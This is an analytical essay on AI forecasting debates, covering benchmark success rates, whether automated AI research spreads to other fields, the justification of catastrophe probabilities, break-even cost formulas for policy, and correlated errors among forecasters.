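These results are less discouraging for AI than they look, because a small gain in quality can greatly increase the number of acceptable projects. Suppose a project has k requirements and an AI meets each one with probability p, independently of the others:

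Chance of meeting every requirement = pᵏ

If a project has 20 requirements and an AI has an independent 84 percent chance of meeting each one, it completes only 3 percent of projects. If that chance rises to 97 percent, it completes 54 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows why a low success rate is weak evidence that automation is far away. A company could see almost no benefit from several generations of AI and then be able to hand over many tasks within a year or two. Hong and colleagues similarly expect people to hand over each task once AI reaches the required quality.

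The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index weakens the claim that AI improves only at tests, although some of the gain came from better software around the models. Customers also pay for what AI can already do, and revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. But the criticism that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to doing whole jobs still applies. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index or GDPval would not mean AI could do a whole job, because each task is clearly defined and largely self-contained.

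### Whether automated AI research leads quickly to everything else

The AI Futures Project and Zvi Mowshowitz both expect that once AI can replace human AI researchers, it will fairly soon match the top experts in virtually every field. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reasons that a company with such a system can use it to build better AI, which then builds better AI again. Cotra's 2022 revision of her timeline relied on a similar argument.

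METR's report on Anthropic is strong evidence only for the start of this process. As Tadepalli objected, it concerns AI research and not the step from there to other fields. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the usual evidence about AI research, because most tests of AI's ability to automate it use tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In one of their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by agents based on leading models.

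The reply is that automated AI researchers could work on the missing skills too. If AI struggles with open-ended work because it needs too much training data, they could look for methods that need less. Nobody can rule this out, and human researchers have already made AI much more efficient. But this works only if research can find a substitute for slow, real-world experience. An AI can run a coding experiment in minutes, but it has to wait months or years to learn whether its business strategy or medical treatment worked.

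Even AI that surpasses every human expert might change the world slowly. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A simple formula shows how such a delay limits the benefit:

New total time = time for steps AI can't speed up + (time for other steps / speedup)

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. Even instant discovery would leave six years of testing. Getting the drug to patients sooner than that requires shortening the trials, for example by replacing some of them with computer simulations. Kapoor and colleagues want more research on changes like this. They criticize both people who treat existing rules as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to do away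 with them.

The example counts against using the AI Futures Project's dates to predict when diseases will disappear or economic growth will take off. It does not contradict the dates themselves, which only forecast when AI will be able to do desk work.

The faster progress at Anthropic has weakened the claim that AI can't meaningfully speed up its own development. But no company has yet had a system that could replace its researchers, so this progress doesn't show how long AI would take to go from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything. The assumption that this step would be quick is the least tested, and the forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two depend on it most.

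### Whether the probability of catastrophe can guide policy

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor examine three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One is to count similar past events. Car insurers can do this because many similar drivers have had accidents. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

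titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a related point about data. Researchers can estimate the chance of an unusually deadly terrorist attack by extending the pattern of smaller attacks. AI has caused too few deaths for this. Even if it were possible, the result would describe the AI of the past, while people worry about the AI of the future.

The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how often small ones strike and can calculate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government decisions. Some estimates, like Cotra's, are based on the human brain's computation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these much shakier than the asteroid calculation and note that they don't address loss of control.

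That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. After months of debate in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, lower by a factor of at least 100.

A good track record could still justify trusting someone's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary scores barely register exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability, and the other does too but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. The average difference in their Brier scores is:

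Difference = 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck affects scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the forecasters would have to answer about a trillion questions before there was a 95 percent chance that the better one would have the better score.

The trillion figure overstates the difficulty. It assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. An organizer could instead ask only about unlikely events. A forecaster who assigns a 1 percent probability to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen. If her probabilities are right, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none happen, so a few hundred questions could expose a habit of exaggerating. The more basic objection, which nobody has answered, is that the organizer could not show that her skill with other unlikely events carries over to human extinction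 from AI.

Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think forecasters who are very unsure of a small risk have reason to choose an estimate near the top of their range.

People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret as vaguely as before.

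### What a policymaker can do with uncertain numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify to a reasonable skeptic. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of the practice.

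Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their essay's claim that restricting AI would make things worse. By the same logic, governments should also check that a policy is good enough if the risk turns out to be high. The essay doesn't answer this well. It puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a principle about liberty and not evidence that the risk is low.

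How much precision a government needs depends on the policy. A policy is worth its cost when the risk is above this level:

Break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × damage)

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. A testing rule that costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk pays off if the risk is above 0.1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts, so both groups should support the rule. A halt to AI development that costs $3 trillion and removes half the risk pays off only if the risk is above 6 percent. The two groups should disagree about the halt, and the government cannot use any record of past forecasts to decide which group to believe.

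The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about expensive restrictions more than their advice to set the numbers aside. For cheap measures, a rough estimate may be enough unless even the superforecasters' estimate is more than 20 times too high, which Narayanan and Kapoor think it might be. Readers can at least see from a published number that the decision depends on this, which they couldn't see from a phrase such as "a serious risk".

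Forecasters also have to specify what they assume people will do about the risk. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a world in which people make no special effort to cut emissions. AI has no clear baseline like this, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two people may therefore give different probabilities because one assumes much more safety work than the other. A forecaster can fix part of this problem by giving separate probabilities for different policies, but most published estimates are a single number.

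AI's progress since 2024 has little bearing on these objections to risk estimates. It has made powerful AI in the near future more likely, along with the dangers such AI could bring. But there is still no comparable past event, no theory of how people lose control, and no way to score forecasts of extinction.

### Whether agreement among forecasters means much

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasting community, with its ties to effective altruism, attracts people who already worry about AI. In AI safety circles, a high estimate of the danger can signal commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with a group of election forecasters who always favored the incumbent. Their bias would become obvious after a few elections, but a shared bias about extinction could last indefinitely.

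A standard formula shows how much a shared outlook reduces the value of agreement. If n forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred provide only about as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but shared donors, friends and data probably raise it.

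Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and several other commentators moved their forecasts earlier. Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. These responses shouldn't count as several independent warnings, because they partly reflect one investigation whose best evidence outsiders can't see. Tadepalli thought people were revising their forecasts too quickly and called the changes "suspiciously asymmetric". In 2025, however, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later in response to evidence, which partly answers the charge of asymmetry.

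The forecasters also disagree too much for groupthink to fully explain their views. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, put the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, disagreeing with the AI Futures Project. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Even members of the AI Futures Project gave dates for automated coding that were years apart.

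Epoch's researchers also disagree. Ege Erdil does not expect the very fast growth that his own GATE model produces. In February 2026, Anson Ho expected AI to do large parts of his job by about 2029 but to need several more years to replace him. He warned that people who reduce a job to a list of tasks will predict automation too early, because new obstacles appear once AI has mastered the old ones. Former Epoch staff founded both Mechanize and Apollo Research, which have very different aims.

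This variety is good evidence that nobody enforces a common view, but it is weaker evidence of independence, because people who disagree about dates can still rely on the same data. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a more distant position. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. It also warns that readers won over by OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 may have misunderstood the argument, which does not depend on AI's abilities falling short. For the same reason, the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute the argument, though a theory compatible with either result needs other tests.

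Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's new nonprofit, STABL, plans to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, using improved models each time. Like the AI Futures Project, they have a position to defend. But they expected slower progress, so if their reviewers begin accepting papers written by AI, that result should persuade skeptics more than another forecast of rapid progress from the AI Futures Project would.
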